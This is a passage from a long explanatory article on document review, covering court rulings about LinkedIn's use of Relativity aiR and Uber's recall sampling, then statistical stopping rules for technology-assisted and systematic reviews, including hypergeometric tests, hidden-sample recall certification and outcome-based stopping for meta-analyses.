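She allowed the cull because the plaintiffs objected to culling in general and had not shown that any of the 25 strings was too narrow. eDiscovery Today's *Discovery on Discovery Over Defendant's Use of Relativity aiR Denied* (2026) quotes her as saying their concern "might be warranted" if they had. She also considered the cost, since two custodians alone had about 800 gigabytes of files and LinkedIn would have had to process several terabytes without the cull. She told the parties to discuss the search strings within 21 days and left the plaintiffs free to return to court if the parties couldn't agree.

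Arnold & Porter's *Court Declines to Give Generative AI Review Special Scrutiny* (2026) traces this part of the ruling to two earlier decisions that allowed keyword culling before TAR, *In re Biomet* (2013) and *Livingston v. City of Chicago* (2020). But in *FCA US v. Cummins* (2017), Judge Avern Cohn called applying TAR to the whole collection before any keyword search "the preferred method". In that order, the software classifies every document, though Cohn also allowed the parties to cull its results with search terms afterwards, which could still remove responsive documents. He chose "rather reluctantly", after the two companies couldn't agree on the order of the steps.

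Beeler gave two reasons for refusing the validation metrics. The first was the court's order on electronic documents, which required a party to disclose that it intended to use TAR. She treated Relativity aiR as "a form of Technology Assisted Review". LinkedIn had disclosed the tool and answered follow-up questions, which was more than the order required. ACEDS's *You Can't Compel What You Didn't Negotiate* (2026) notes that the parties negotiated those terms in 2023 without considering review by language models, and never tried to amend them.

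Her second reason was that the plaintiffs wanted "discovery on discovery", meaning information about how the other side had searched rather than about the facts of the case. Courts disfavour such requests, and she followed *Taylor v. Google* (2024), which allows them only if the requesting party shows a specific deficiency. The plaintiffs had pointed only to the size of the review population, 204,444 documents, and she held that this number alone didn't show that anything was wrong.

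### How much the ruling settles

The order doesn't bind other courts. The plaintiffs never objected to a language model making the final decisions, so Beeler didn't have to decide whether the tool was accurate enough. In *Court Evaluates Generative AI Review Under Established Discovery Principles*, Toal, Chepiga and Gotler (2026) argue that the process around the tool, including the sampling and validation, made LinkedIn's use of it defensible. But the plaintiffs and the judge had only a description of that process. According to the order, people were checking samples, but the plaintiffs had no way to learn the results.

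Lawyers also disagree about how new LinkedIn's method was. Berman, Ghavi and colleagues (2026), in *When the AI Is the Reviewer*, contrast it with traditional TAR, in which software prioritises documents and a lawyer judges whether each one is responsive. ComplexDiscovery replies that predictive coding has long excluded documents that nobody read. The contrast holds for the documents that the software selects, because the people who check a traditional TAR selection can remove irrelevant ones, and LinkedIn's plan gave up most of that protection. But ComplexDiscovery is right about the documents that the software discards, because the same people could never recover a responsive one. LinkedIn's method was therefore much less new in how it affected recall.

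Six months earlier, Britain's Competition Appeal Tribunal had been more guarded in *Gormsen v. Meta*, declining to require or forbid AI-assisted review. ComplexDiscovery, citing the law firm Burges Salmon, reports that the tribunal considered the technology neither experimental nor generally inappropriate if it assists human reviewers under rigorous checks. The tribunal doubted whether language models would cope with such a complex case. It accepted software that helps people review, whereas LinkedIn used software to replace most of the human review for responsiveness.

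By early August, ComplexDiscovery had found no further order about LinkedIn's search strings. Berman (2026) reports in *Ten depositions are too few for this case* that a 17 July ruling in the same lawsuit concerned how many witnesses the plaintiffs could question. The more revealing development came from a different case in the same court, one day after Beeler's order entered the docket.

### Proving a gap from outside

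In *Federal Trade Commission v. Uber*, the company had produced about 18,000 documents from its custodians and described the production as 25% complete. The commission estimated a total of about 72,000, which it called "shockingly low". Uber replied that the 25% figure excluded messages from Slack, a workplace chat service, and that the total would be nearer 156,000. The two sides also disagreed about why only 10% of the documents under review were responsive. Uber blamed broad search terms, while the commission suspected that Uber's reviewers were reading the commission's requests too narrowly.

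eDiscovery Today's *Random Sample of Training Documents Granted by Court* (2026) reports that Judge Thomas Hixson refused to raise Uber's recall target from 75% to 85%, because the production deadline was only 11 days away. But he ordered Uber to hand over a random sample of 300 non-privileged documents that its reviewers had marked as not responsive when they first trained the software. On the dispute over the 10% rate, he wrote that there was "no real way to answer that question without data".

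That remark applies equally to LinkedIn. Suppose 40,000 of its 204,444 documents were responsive. The plaintiffs would receive 32,000 of them at 80% recall and 20,000 at 50%. Even if they read every page, they couldn't tell which recall LinkedIn had achieved, because they wouldn't know that the total was 40,000. They could tell from a sample of the discard pile. If everything LinkedIn produced was responsive, 400 discarded documents would contain about 19 responsive ones on average at 80% recall and 43 at 50%. But only LinkedIn has the discard pile, so under Beeler's order the plaintiffs must show a deficiency before they can see the evidence most likely to reveal one.

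The plaintiffs have other ways to look for gaps. ComplexDiscovery suggests comparing the production with other sources and watching for missing custodians and missing parts of email threads. If another company produces an email from a LinkedIn executive that LinkedIn's own production lacks, the plaintiffs have something specific to take to the judge. Comparing sources works best for correspondence with outsiders and is much less likely to reveal a missing exchange between two LinkedIn employees. In an antitrust case, the plaintiffs may want those internal discussions most.

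Even an elusion estimate would have covered only part of the process, because a sample of the documents the tool discarded can't include any that the search strings had already removed. To estimate end-to-end recall, LinkedIn would also have had to sample the files outside the 204,444. The plaintiffs' two complaints were therefore connected, even though they received separate rulings.

Hixson's order let the commission check how Uber's people had labelled training documents, but it didn't extend to checking how many responsive documents the trained software missed. A review like LinkedIn's has no training documents to hand over. The closest equivalent is the prompt, which Berman and colleagues advise lawyers to treat as work product, the legal category that protects a lawyer's preparation for a case. They consider it an open question whether courts will accept that. If courts do, and if they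 also refuse elusion estimates, opponents will have less to inspect in prompt-based reviews than they had under older forms of TAR.

The two orders can be partly reconciled. Berman and colleagues point out that an agreed protocol limited what LinkedIn had to disclose, and they expect courts to rule differently where no such protocol exists. Still, the commission's complaint about low numbers was hardly more specific than the LinkedIn plaintiffs' complaint about 204,444 documents. Hixson treated the lack of information as a reason to order a sample, while Beeler treated it as a failure of proof.

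### Cost, delay and the lawyer's signature

Judges have practical reasons for demanding a specific deficiency first. Arguing over how a party searched takes time and money but does nothing to establish what happened between the parties, and a suspicious opponent can always ask for one more figure. Disclosing an elusion rate would invite arguments about how the party drew the sample, who labelled it and whether the margin of error was small enough. Those arguments would cost both sides money and delay the trial. Davies, Wenzel and Guruli (2026), in *Discovery Ruling Shows How Extant Rules Mesh With AI Tools*, call Beeler's order "welcome guidance" on such disputes.

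Cost is a convincing reason not to make LinkedIn process several terabytes, but a less convincing reason to let it withhold the results of checks it was already making. Its reviewers were reading samples from each category of the tool's decisions, including the documents marked as not responsive. If they drew that sample at random, they had most of what they needed for an elusion estimate, and the extra expense would have come mainly from disputes over the estimate. In *City of Rockford*, Johnston required evidence of the burden before he would accept it as an objection.

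The other protection is the certification under Rule 26(g), which makes the lawyer who signs a response responsible for the inquiry behind it. A judge can therefore presume that the inquiry was adequate until someone shows otherwise. ComplexDiscovery argues that when people don't read most of the documents, that inquiry has to consist of designing the prompt, sampling and keeping records of validation. A lawyer who can't explain those steps would have trouble defending the signature.

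But a signature proves only that the lawyer believes the search was adequate. The lawyers in the STAIRS study also stated in writing that they were satisfied, and their searches had found only about 20% of the relevant documents, even though they were looking for evidence to help their own client. A lawyer who certifies a production to an opponent has less reason to worry about what is missing, and faces a sanction only if somebody discovers the omission. The certification is much stronger evidence if the lawyer has seen a sample of the discard pile, but an opponent who cannot see the results has to trust that the lawyer looked.

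Courts have sometimes let a party check the other side's review. HaystackID's *2026 eDiscovery Guidance from 2025 Cases* describes a June 2025 order in the passenger litigation, where Uber was requesting documents from the plaintiffs. The plaintiffs had to produce material from their social media accounts, and the court let Uber review samples of their activity, see which items the plaintiffs' lawyers had marked as responsive, and negotiate over disputed items.

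Parties can also agree on disclosure before the review begins. ACEDS contrasts *Schulte* with *James v. Cerebras Systems*, where the parties agreed to exchange nearly all the figures that the LinkedIn plaintiffs failed to obtain. Such an agreement is easier to reach when each side holds a large collection and wants to check the other's search. Subscribers suing LinkedIn have few documents of their own to search, so they have less to offer in return for the company's validation results.

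## The case for a statistical guarantee before stopping

A company like LinkedIn, or a medical team partway down a ranked list, cannot know its recall without sampling the documents it has left unread. Some researchers therefore argue for a stricter standard than a target or a reasonable process. They argue that reviewers should choose a recall target and a confidence level, assume they have missed the target, and keep reading until the evidence is strong enough to reject that assumption. Callaghan and Müller-Hansen (2020), in *Statistical stopping criteria for automated screening in systematic reviews*, turned this into a hypothesis test. A team that passes it can reject, at a 5% significance level, the hypothesis that its recall is below 95%.

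The 5% means that if recall were below the target, a valid test would let the team stop by mistake at most one time in twenty. It is not the probability that this particular review fell short.

### The usual ways of deciding when to stop

The simplest rule is to stop after a fixed number of rounds of training and reading. This makes the cost predictable, but Yang, Lewis and Frieder (2021) point out in *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* that it doesn't account for how many relevant documents there are or how hard they are to find.

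Under the "2399" rule, a team stops once it has read 2,399 documents plus 1.2 for every relevant one it has found. A team that has found 5,000 relevant documents would stop after reading 8,399. The number 2,399 is the size of the random sample needed for a margin of error of two percentage points, as in *City of Rockford*, and e-discovery practitioners became attached to it. But the documents at the top of a ranked list are not a random sample, so reading 2,399 of them does not provide that margin of error.

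Another rule looks for the bend, or knee, in the discovery curve, which plots the relevant documents found against the documents read. The curve rises steeply while the software is finding relevant documents easily, then flattens. Suppose a team found 400 relevant documents in its first 1,000 and 49 in the next 1,000. The knee rule compares the two slopes, adding one to the later count so that it never divides by zero:

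(400 ÷ 1,000) ÷ (50 ÷ 1,000) = 8

Once a team has found 150 relevant documents, it can stop at a ratio of 6. With fewer, the rule requires a sharper bend, such as a ratio of 106 when the team has found 50. Cormack and Grossman designed the rule for a recall of 70% and did not explain how to adapt it to other targets.

Medical reviewers often stop after a run of irrelevant citations, such as 50 or 200 in a row. Lawyers have a similar rule for batches, stopping when, say, no more than 20 documents in a batch of 200 are relevant. The batch rule has an economic justification, because by then the team is reading at least ten documents for each relevant one it finds, and a court might consider further reading disproportionate. But a low rate of relevant documents in the unread pile (low elusion) does not imply high recall.

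A run of 50 irrelevant citations is weak evidence even about the rate of relevant citations among those still unread. If the 50 were a random sample of 5,000 unread citations, up to about 290 of the 5,000 could still be relevant, at 95% confidence. The evidence is usually stronger because the 50 come from the top of a ranked list, but how much stronger depends on the software.

Boetje and van de Schoot (2024), in *The SAFE procedure*, combine several rules of thumb. *The AI risk repository*, a review that used the procedure, describes how its team first labelled a random 1% of the records and then aimed to continue until four conditions held:

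- the team had marked all the key papers it already knew about as relevant
- it had screened at least twice the estimated number of relevant records
- it had screened more than 10% of all records
- none of the last 50 records was relevant

If fewer than 5% of the records are relevant, the second condition is easier to meet than the third, so it adds little in the searches where relevant studies are hardest to find. The known papers are a useful check, but they are probably easier to find than the unknown ones. SAFE also includes a change of ranking model and a later verification step, according to *Changing organizational culture in community sport*, another review that used it. These steps give the team another chance to find studies that the first model ranked low.

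A team that estimates the number of relevant documents at the start and stops after finding 95% of that number can miss its recall target or save no work. Callaghan and Müller-Hansen calculated the outcomes for 20,000 documents, of which 500 are relevant, with an opening random sample of 1,000. In 48% of cases, the team stops below 95% recall. In another 29%, the sample overestimates the total by so much that the team never reaches its stopping point and reads everything. In the remaining 23%, the method meets the target and saves work.

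### How the rules performed in simulations

Callaghan and Müller-Hansen tested stopping rules on 21 finished reviews, including the 15 drug reviews that Cohen and colleagues had used. They simulated each review 100 times, with software that ranked the documents and revealed the original reviewers' decisions in batches of 20. The target was 95% recall.

Stopping after 50 irrelevant documents in a row saved 41% of the reading on average but missed the target in 39% of the runs. Waiting for 200 was also unreliable. Stopping at an estimate from an opening sample missed the target in about 40% of the runs, and the most common saving was zero. In a later commentary, *Computer-assisted screening in systematic evidence synthesis requires robust and well-evaluated stopping criteria* (2024), Callaghan, Müller-Hansen and colleagues report that one run in twenty under the 50-in-a-row rule had a recall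 of 53% or lower.

Yang and colleagues used a different, larger collection of about 160,000 news articles sorted into subject categories. They ran ten simulated reviews for each of 45 categories, which ranged from rare to common and from easy to hard. They measured how far recall was from the target when the review stopped, and how much reading the review took compared with the minimum possible. If a run stopped before reaching the target, they added the reading it still needed to get there.

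The table converts their mean squared errors into percentage points by taking the square root. Cost is a multiple of the cheapest possible review.

| Rule | Error, 70% target | Cost, 70% target | Error, 90% target | Cost, 90% target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee | 18 | 2.42 | 17 | 2.36 |
| "2399" | 26 | 3.76 | 30 | 3.42 |
| One poor batch | 50 | 13.72 | 63 | 10.34 |
| Poor batch, then three more rounds | 35 | 5.19 | 42 | 3.57 |
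| Callaghan and Müller-Hansen's ranked test | 25 | 12.28 | 9 | 17.33 |
| QuantCI | 21 | 2.38 | 14 | 3.35 |

QuantCI is Yang and colleagues' own rule. It adds up the software's predicted probabilities of relevance to estimate how many relevant documents remain, and stops the review when the lower end of a confidence interval for recall reaches the target. It did well, but it depends on those probabilities being accurate and provides no statistical guarantee.

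These error figures count recall above the target as error, so they penalize cautious rules. At a 90% target, however, a review can overshoot by at most ten points, so an error of 17 or 30 points means that some reviews fell far short. The ranked test's error of nine points is about what it would get if it reached 99% recall every time. It was the most reliable rule at the 90% target, but it required by far the most review.

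Yang and colleagues described the fixed-rounds rule but did not include it in these results. SAFE appeared three years after the two comparisons, so neither included it.

### A test on the unread documents

In Callaghan and Müller-Hansen's main method, the team reads from the top of the ranked list, then switches to a random sample of the unread documents. That sample provides the evidence for stopping.

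Suppose the team has found 190 relevant documents, 5,000 remain unread, and the target is 95%. If 10 relevant documents remain, recall is 190 out of 200, which just meets the target. If 11 remain, recall is 190 out of 201, or 94.5%. Missing the target therefore means that at least 11 relevant documents are still in the pile. In general, the smallest number that would mean a miss is

K = ⌊(a + k) ÷ t − a + 1⌋

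where a is the number of relevant documents found before random sampling began, k is the number found in the random sample, t is the recall target, and the brackets mean rounding down.

The team draws n documents at random from the N unread ones, without putting any back. If the pile contains K relevant documents, the number in the sample follows the hypergeometric distribution, which describes draws without replacement. The team calculates the probability of finding k or fewer:

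p = P(X ≤ k), where X ~ Hypergeometric(N, K, n)

If p is below 0.05, screening stops. Larger values of K, the number of relevant documents in the pile, don't need to be tested because they would make so few in the sample even less likely.

The calculation is simplest when the sample contains no relevant documents. A random sample of n documents misses any particular one of the 5,000 with probability 1 − n/5,000. It misses all 11 with a probability of about

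(1 − n/5,000)¹¹

This falls to 0.05 when n is about 1,190, so the team must read that many random documents, or 24% of the pile, and find nothing relevant. If it finds one relevant document, the threshold rises from 11 to 12 and the sample must grow to about 1,690.

The required sample size depends heavily on how many relevant documents the team has already found. If it has found 950 and the same 5,000 are unread, recall falls below a 95% target only if at least 51 relevant documents remain, and reading about 280 random documents without finding a relevant one would rule that out. If it has found only 19, two remaining relevant documents would put recall below the target, so the team would have to read about 3,880 of the 5,000 to rule that out.

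In one of the 21 test reviews, the software ranked the documents very well, but a team could not have confirmed this without reading thousands more. The review had 47 relevant documents among 5,999, and the ranked list reached 95% recall with 45 found and 5,029 still unread. To stop there, a team would have to rule out three or more relevant documents among the unread ones, which takes a random sample of about 3,200 with no relevant documents in it. Two relevant documents did remain, so a sample that large would contain at least one of them 86% of the time, and the team would have to read still more.

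### Where the 17% saving comes from

Callaghan and Müller-Hansen's test with random sampling saved an average of 15% of the reading and missed the 95% target in 3.29% of runs. They also tried a version without random sampling, the ranked test in the table, which treats the most recent stretch of ranked reading as if it were a random sample. After each document, the software calculates p for every possible starting point of that stretch, and the team stops when the lowest p is below 0.05. This version saved 17% and missed the target in 0.95% of runs.

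The often-quoted 17% therefore comes from the version with the weaker mathematical basis. That version assumes that documents near the top of the list should be at least as likely to be relevant as the rest of the pile. If so, a long stretch with few relevant documents is even better evidence than a random sample that few remain. The simulations support that assumption, but it could fail if the software has learned to recognise one kind of relevant document and ranks another kind at the bottom. Reading the top of the list would then reveal little about the missing kind, whereas a random sample would draw from the whole pile.

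The average also covers very different reviews. Six of the 21 had fewer than 600 documents, which leaves little reading to save, and Callaghan and Müller-Hansen deliberately used basic ranking software. They expect the test to suit large collections with a substantial share of relevant documents, where the extra reading is small compared with what the ranking saves. Yang and colleagues' results are less encouraging, since their collection was large and the ranked test still required 17 times the minimum reading at a 90% target. They found the test overshot most on the easier categories, where the ranking is least like a random order. Even 17 times the minimum can leave most of a collection unread. If the shortest possible review reads 2,000 of 160,000 documents, one that reads 17 times as many still leaves 126,000 unread.

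Callaghan and Müller-Hansen, who invented the test, called it "overly conservative" in a 2023 conference abstract, *Trustworthy stopping criteria for reliable work savings from machine learning prioritised screening*. They propose a version based on a biased urn. The original test treats the pile of documents like an urn from which every ball is equally likely to come out. In a biased urn, some balls are more likely to come out, just as relevant documents are more likely to come up early when good software ranks the pile.

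If each relevant document in the worked example were five times as likely to come up as an irrelevant one, a run of about 270 irrelevant documents would be enough, instead of 1,190. The abstract reports savings close to the theoretical maximum, but only "when the bias parameter can be accurately optimised", and it gives no figures. That is difficult during a review, because the team doesn't know how much more likely the remaining relevant documents are to come up than the irrelevant ones. If the true factor is two and the team assumes five, it will stop too early.

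### Certifying recall with a hidden sample

Lewis, Yang and Frieder (2021), in *Certifying One-Phase Technology-Assisted Reviews*, take the random sample at the beginning instead. Reviewers read random documents from the whole collection until they have found a set number of relevant ones. They keep these labels from the people and software doing the main review, which can proceed in any order. During the main review, someone counts how many of the relevant documents from the sample it has found.

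If the main review has found 80% of all relevant documents, each hidden document has an 80% chance of being among them. With 14 hidden documents, the chance that a review at 80% recall has found them all is 0.8¹⁴, or 4.4%. At lower recall, the chance is smaller. If the team waits until the review has found all 14, it can therefore certify at least 80% recall with 95% confidence. Thirteen would not be enough, since 0.8¹³ is 5.5%. Certifying 95% recall with the same confidence requires 59 hidden documents, because 0.95⁵⁹ is 4.8%.

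The number of documents people must read to collect these 59 relevant ones depends on prevalence. It is about 5,900 at 1% prevalence and about 29,500 at 0.2%. The test review has only 47 relevant documents, so a team would need the exact hypergeometric calculation instead.

Insisting on every hidden document is risky, since one labelling mistake can keep the review going almost to the end. Lewis and colleagues' general rule, the Quantile Binomial Confidence Bound (QBCB), allows some to remain unfound. For r hidden documents and a recall target t, the team stops when it finds the jth, where j is the smallest number that satisfies

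Σ (from k = 0 to j − 1) of C(r, k) tᵏ (1 − t)ʳ⁻ᵏ ≥ 0.95

C(r, k) is the number of ways to choose k documents from r. The sum is the probability that a review exactly at the target has found fewer than j of the hidden documents. Because that probability is at least 95%, a review that has found j of them has probably gone past the target. For example, to certify 95% recall with one hidden document still missing, a team needs 93 hidden documents instead of the 59 it needs when none are missing.

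Lewis and colleagues found, surprisingly, that the smallest sample often leads to the most expensive review. The table shows some of their stopping points for an 80% recall target, the average recall each gives, and how many randomly chosen documents must be read at 1% prevalence.

| Hidden relevant documents | Must find | Average recall at stopping | Random documents to read |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 14 | 93% | 1,400 |
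| 30 | 28 | 90% | 3,000 |
| 129 | 111 | 85% | 12,900 |
| 457 | 380 | 83% | 45,700 |

All four rows give the same guarantee. But with only 14 hidden documents, the team has to keep reviewing until it finds the last one, which may be far down the list. In one simulated news category, the worst run with 14 hidden documents took 152,324 document readings in a collection of about 160,000. A sample of 129 required the fewest readings in the worst case for that category. For articles about Algeria, the smallest sample required the fewest readings. Only 0.24% of the documents were relevant, so finding each extra hidden document took about 410 random readings, while the ranked review found everything quickly.

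Overshooting a recall target matters more to lawyers than to medical reviewers. Lewis and colleagues point out that a litigant who must give an opponent 80% of the responsive documents gains nothing by handing over 90%. A medical team that finds extra studies at least improves its review.

### Why a team cannot keep testing until it passes

A 95% guarantee allows a review with recall below the target a 5% chance of passing. If a team fails the test, reads a little more, draws a new sample and tests again, the review gets another chance to pass by luck. Suppose recall stays just below the target through ten separate tests, each with a 5% chance of passing. The chance of passing at least one is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. In practice, recall rises between tests, so the chance would usually be lower, but it can still be well above 5%.

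In many legal reviews, the team reads until the software seems to have run out of relevant documents, samples the discard pile, and resumes reading if the sample contains too many relevant documents. Landow's protocol worked the same way: predictive coding would continue whenever estimated recall fell below 75%. Continuing after a bad result is sensible, but it is a mistake to report the final, successful sample as if it had been the only one.

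The bias can arise even with a single sample if the team keeps checking it. Lewis and colleagues give an example in which every document in a large collection is relevant and the target is 50% recall. If the hidden sample has ten documents and the team stops as soon as the review has found five of them, recall will average only about 45%, because the team stops too soon whenever the first five happen to turn up early. To be 95% confident of 50% recall, the team would have to wait until the review had found nine of the ten.

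QBCB avoids the problem by fixing the stopping point in advance, at the jth hidden document. The team can check the count as often as it likes because the calculation already accounts for where that document might turn up.

Callaghan and Müller-Hansen recalculate p after every document and acknowledge that they have not dealt with repeated testing formally. This seems to matter little for the random-sampling version of their test. When they simulated a million random samples in each of six scenarios, the test stopped too early in about 5% of cases whenever recall was below target at the start. The worked example helps to explain why. If 11 relevant documents remain and sampling finds one, recall becomes 191 out of 201, or just over 95%. Any later pass is then correct, so there is only one opportunity for error. The version without random sampling uses the lowest p from all possible starting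 points, and its low error rate depends on the ranking being good enough to compensate.

### The least an audit can cost

In the 2026 preprint *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation*, Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari ask whether a better test could provide the same guarantee with much less reading. They study any process that selects some items from a collection and discards the rest. They first prove that labels on the selected items cannot put a useful limit on how much the process missed. For example, two collections could have identical selected documents, even if every discarded document is relevant in one and none is relevant in the other. A person who reads only the selected documents, as the lawyers in the STAIRS study did, could not tell the two collections apart.

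They then prove a minimum cost. Suppose an audit must rule out m or more relevant documents in a discard pile of N₀. It may wrongly pass a bad pile with probability δ, and may fail to pass a pile with nothing relevant in it with probability β. However cleverly it chooses what to read next, it must on average read at least

(1 − β − δ) × N₀ ÷ m

discarded documents when the pile is clean. In the worked example, N₀ is 5,000 and m is 11. If both error rates are 5%, the minimum is about 410 documents, compared with 1,190 for the simple random sample. A better design might therefore save up to two-thirds of the sampling, but it couldn't reduce the sample to 50 documents. The minimum also grows as m shrinks, so the high cost of certifying reviews with few relevant documents is not a peculiarity of one test.

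The proof applies to audits that must be valid wherever the relevant documents are. A biased-urn test can go below the minimum because it assumes that the software tends to put relevant documents first, so part of its guarantee depends on that assumption.

According to Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari, if an audit fails and the team studies the missed documents to improve its search, those labels can no longer certify the improved version. The team needs a fresh sample, or a procedure designed beforehand to allow several attempts. They offer one way to run several tests without lowering the error rate allowed for each. Suppose a team is deciding whether to keep the top 50,000, 40,000 or 30,000 documents on a fixed ranked list. It sets a limit on missed documents and tests the widest selection first. If that passes, it tries the next, and it stops at the first failure and keeps the last selection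 that passed. Because the team stops at the first failure instead of retesting until something passes, it can end up with too narrow a selection only if the first one that misses too much passes its test. The chance of that is at most 5%.

All these guarantees assume that people label the sampled documents correctly, and they cover only the collection that the team samples, not end-to-end recall.

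### Whether the guarantee is worth the reading

People who defend rules of thumb point first to the work involved. *The SAFE procedure* presents stopping as a balance between the work of labelling more records and the harm of missing relevant ones, and gives reviewers a clear routine for deciding when to stop. Yang and colleagues add that a random sample can require too much reading. To estimate recall to within five percentage points at 95% confidence, a team needs about 385 relevant documents in its sample, which means reading 38,500 documents at 1% prevalence. That is unreasonable for one investigator looking for key information. *Using Chao's Estimator as a Stopping Criterion for Technology-Assisted Review* (2024), which proposes a different way to estimate what remains, notes that Callaghan and Müller-Hansen's method saves "only 17 %".

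The 38,500 figure is for a precise estimate, but a team that only wants to certify a minimum recall needs a far smaller sample. Fourteen relevant documents, or about 1,400 random ones at the same prevalence, are enough to certify 80% recall, though the main review may then run longer than necessary. Lewis, Yang and Frieder, who wrote the papers on both rules of thumb and certification, treat the two as suited to different jobs. They recommend samples where someone needs a statistical guarantee, as in some legal cases. They also suggest that the lack of valid guarantees had held back continuous active learning in law, noting that the US Justice Department's model agreement for antitrust cases covered only workflows that train first and review afterwards.

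Callaghan and colleagues argue in a 2024 commentary that "arbitrary stopping criteria have no place in high-quality systematic reviews". Stopping after 50 irrelevant records in a row is arbitrary in their sense because nobody can know the right number for a given review until it is over. They want journals to challenge authors who use such rules, and researchers to stop claiming that software saves work unless their experiments include a way of deciding when to stop.

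They also argue that when the ranking software is poor, a cautious test does less harm than a careless rule. The test saves little reading but leaves the team no worse off than screening everything by hand, while the rule loses studies and may bias the conclusion. This is convincing when the team would otherwise have read everything. But Callaghan and colleagues acknowledge, much as Lease and colleagues had suspected, that teams without ranking software may narrow their database queries to keep the screening manageable. A team that expects its stopping test to save only 17% has the same incentive. A broad query followed by a rule of thumb could then find more studies than a narrow query followed by a statistical test, although only the test would provide a guarantee.

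For teams that can't reach 95% recall at 95% confidence, Callaghan and colleagues recommend lowering the recall target or the confidence level and keeping a reliable test. They accept that a rapid review may stop because its time or money has run out, provided that it reports the risk of missed studies. In the review with 45 relevant documents found and 5,029 unread, the team would have to read about 3,200 of the unread documents, chosen at random, and find nothing relevant to certify 95% recall. If it read 1,000 and found nothing relevant, it could still say with 95% confidence that no more than 13 remained, a recall of at least 78%. That is much lower than 95%, but readers would know what the review had established, which they wouldn't if it had stopped after a run of 50 irrelevant documents.

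*TiAb Review Plugin* (2026) describes a browser-based screening tool that lets users stop either after a run of irrelevant records or when Callaghan and Müller-Hansen's test is satisfied, so anyone who wants to finish early can choose the run. Users who choose the test still have to decide whether 95% recall is the right target. *Confidence-Based Stopping Methods for Systematic Reviews* (2026) proposes replacing the recall target with the question of whether the studies already found are enough to answer the review's question.

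## The case for stopping when the conclusion would no longer change

Recall measures the share of relevant documents a search finds, but people usually commission a search to answer a question. A medical team wants to know how well a test or treatment works, and a litigant wants to know what happened. If recall is only a proxy for getting the answer right, a team can stop once the unread documents would no longer change the answer, even if it has found 40% of the relevant documents rather than 95%.

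In its handbook for reviews of diagnostic tests, Cochrane asks reviewers to find as many studies as possible because this should reduce bias and make the estimates more reliable. Norman, Leeflang and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring the impact of screening automation on meta-analyses of diagnostic test accuracy*, suggest that completeness may therefore be only a means to a reliable estimate. They make an exception for reviews meant to list every study, such as those that supply research databases.

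### One study missing out of twenty

Suppose a review pools 20 studies of a blood test to estimate its sensitivity, which in this section means the share of people with a disease whom a medical test detects, not the recall of a search. Nineteen studies each cover 100 people with the disease, and the test detects 80% of them on average. One large study covers 900 people, and the test detects only 60%. Adding up the patients gives these results:

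| Studies pooled | Recall | People with the disease | Detected | Pooled sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 20 | 100% | 2,800 | 2,060 | 73.6% |
| One average small study missing | 95% | 2,700 | 1,980 | 73.3% |
| The large study missing | 95% | 1,900 | 1,520 | 80.0% |

If doctors will adopt only a test that detects at least 75% of cases, losing the large study reverses their decision and losing the small one doesn't, even though recall is 95% in both cases. Meta-analysts usually give large studies less weight than this simple sum does, because they allow for real differences between studies. If all 20 studies counted equally, losing the large one would move the estimate only from 79% to 80%.

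Kusa and Knoth (2023), in *Outcome-based Evaluation of Systematic Review Automation*, measured how missing studies affected 824 outcomes (separate pooled results) in 32 Cochrane reviews of medical interventions. Removing one random publication from each review lowered average recall to 92% and changed 4.6% of the outcomes. Removing five lowered it to 63% and changed 24%. These figures count even tiny changes, but they also include 80 outcomes that could no longer be calculated after five publications were removed, because about half of the outcomes rested on only one or two studies.

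### Is 95% recall necessary or sufficient?

Researchers who built screening software had mostly assumed that a review stays the same if recall is above 95% and may change if it is lower. Norman and colleagues knew of no earlier test of that assumption. They tested it on 48 Cochrane reviews of diagnostic tests, for which they had both the screened citations and the patient counts from each study. These reviews contained 400 meta-analyses with at least three studies each.

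Norman and colleagues' software ranked the citations using a version of Cormack and Grossman's continuous active learning. Each time it reached a relevant study, it recalculated the test's pooled sensitivity and specificity (the share of people without the disease whom the test correctly clears). They then compared the estimates at various stopping points with those from all the studies. The errors below are average differences in percentage points.

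| Stop when | Meta-analyses in which the rule applied | Citations read | Recall | Error in sensitivity | Error in specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall reaches 95% | 41 | 49% | 96% | 0.1 | under 0.1 |
| The last 1,000 citations contain no relevant study | 254 | 39% | 78% | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| The last two studies move the estimate by less than 1 point on average | 57 | 7% | 58% | 1.6 | 0.5 |
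| The last two studies move it by less than 2 points on average | 91 | 4% | 51% | 2.4 | 1.0 |
| The team has found 20 relevant studies | 41 | 5% | 57% | 2.0 | 0.7 |

A recall of 95% was therefore enough to leave the estimate almost unchanged, though the test covered only 41 of the 400 meta-analyses. In a meta-analysis with fewer than 20 studies, missing even one puts recall below 95%. But lower recall could also be enough, since Norman and colleagues found estimates within two points of the final ones at recall as low as 30%. They chose two points as their standard because that was about the average discrepancy when they recalculated published estimates in earlier work.

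The number of studies mattered more than the share found. In meta-analyses of at least five studies, adding the last study moved the estimate by up to 16 points. That maximum fell to 4 points with at least 10 studies, 2 with 20, and 1 with 50. Most meta-analyses never become stable, because too few studies exist. The two-point rule would have let a team stop early in only 91 of the 400 meta-analyses. In the rest, the team would have read everything and often still had an unreliable estimate.

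Norman and colleagues also simulated a combined rule on the largest meta-analysis in each of 38 reviews. Screening stopped once the estimate was moving by less than one point, the team had found 15 studies, or 1,000 citations in a row were irrelevant. On average, this saved 71% of the reading, with a recall of 70% and an error of 1.3 points. No review required screening more than 2,308 citations, whereas full screening required up to 43,363.

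However, averages can hide serious errors in individual meta-analyses. Even with a cautious threshold, the error in a single meta-analysis could reach eight percentage points, enough to make a test with 72% sensitivity look like one with 80%. Norman and colleagues recommend no single cut-off for all reviews. They advise teams to write their tolerance for error into the protocol and to keep screening until every part of the review's question, including any results for patient subgroups, is within that tolerance.

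### Stopping once an estimate clears a threshold

A doctor may need to know only whether a test is good enough, not its precise accuracy. *Confidence-Based Stopping Methods for Systematic Reviews*, by Aaron Fletcher and Mark Stevenson of the University of Sheffield, proposes two stopping rules for this situation. The user first chooses a threshold, such as a sensitivity of 75%. The team then reads down a ranked list and recalculates the pooled estimate after each relevant study.

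The simpler rule, Harmonic Shrinkage, draws a margin around the threshold and narrows it as studies accumulate. For a threshold θ, screening stops after the i-th relevant study if every estimate so far is at least

θ + s(1 − θ) ÷ i

or every estimate so far is at most

θ − sθ ÷ i

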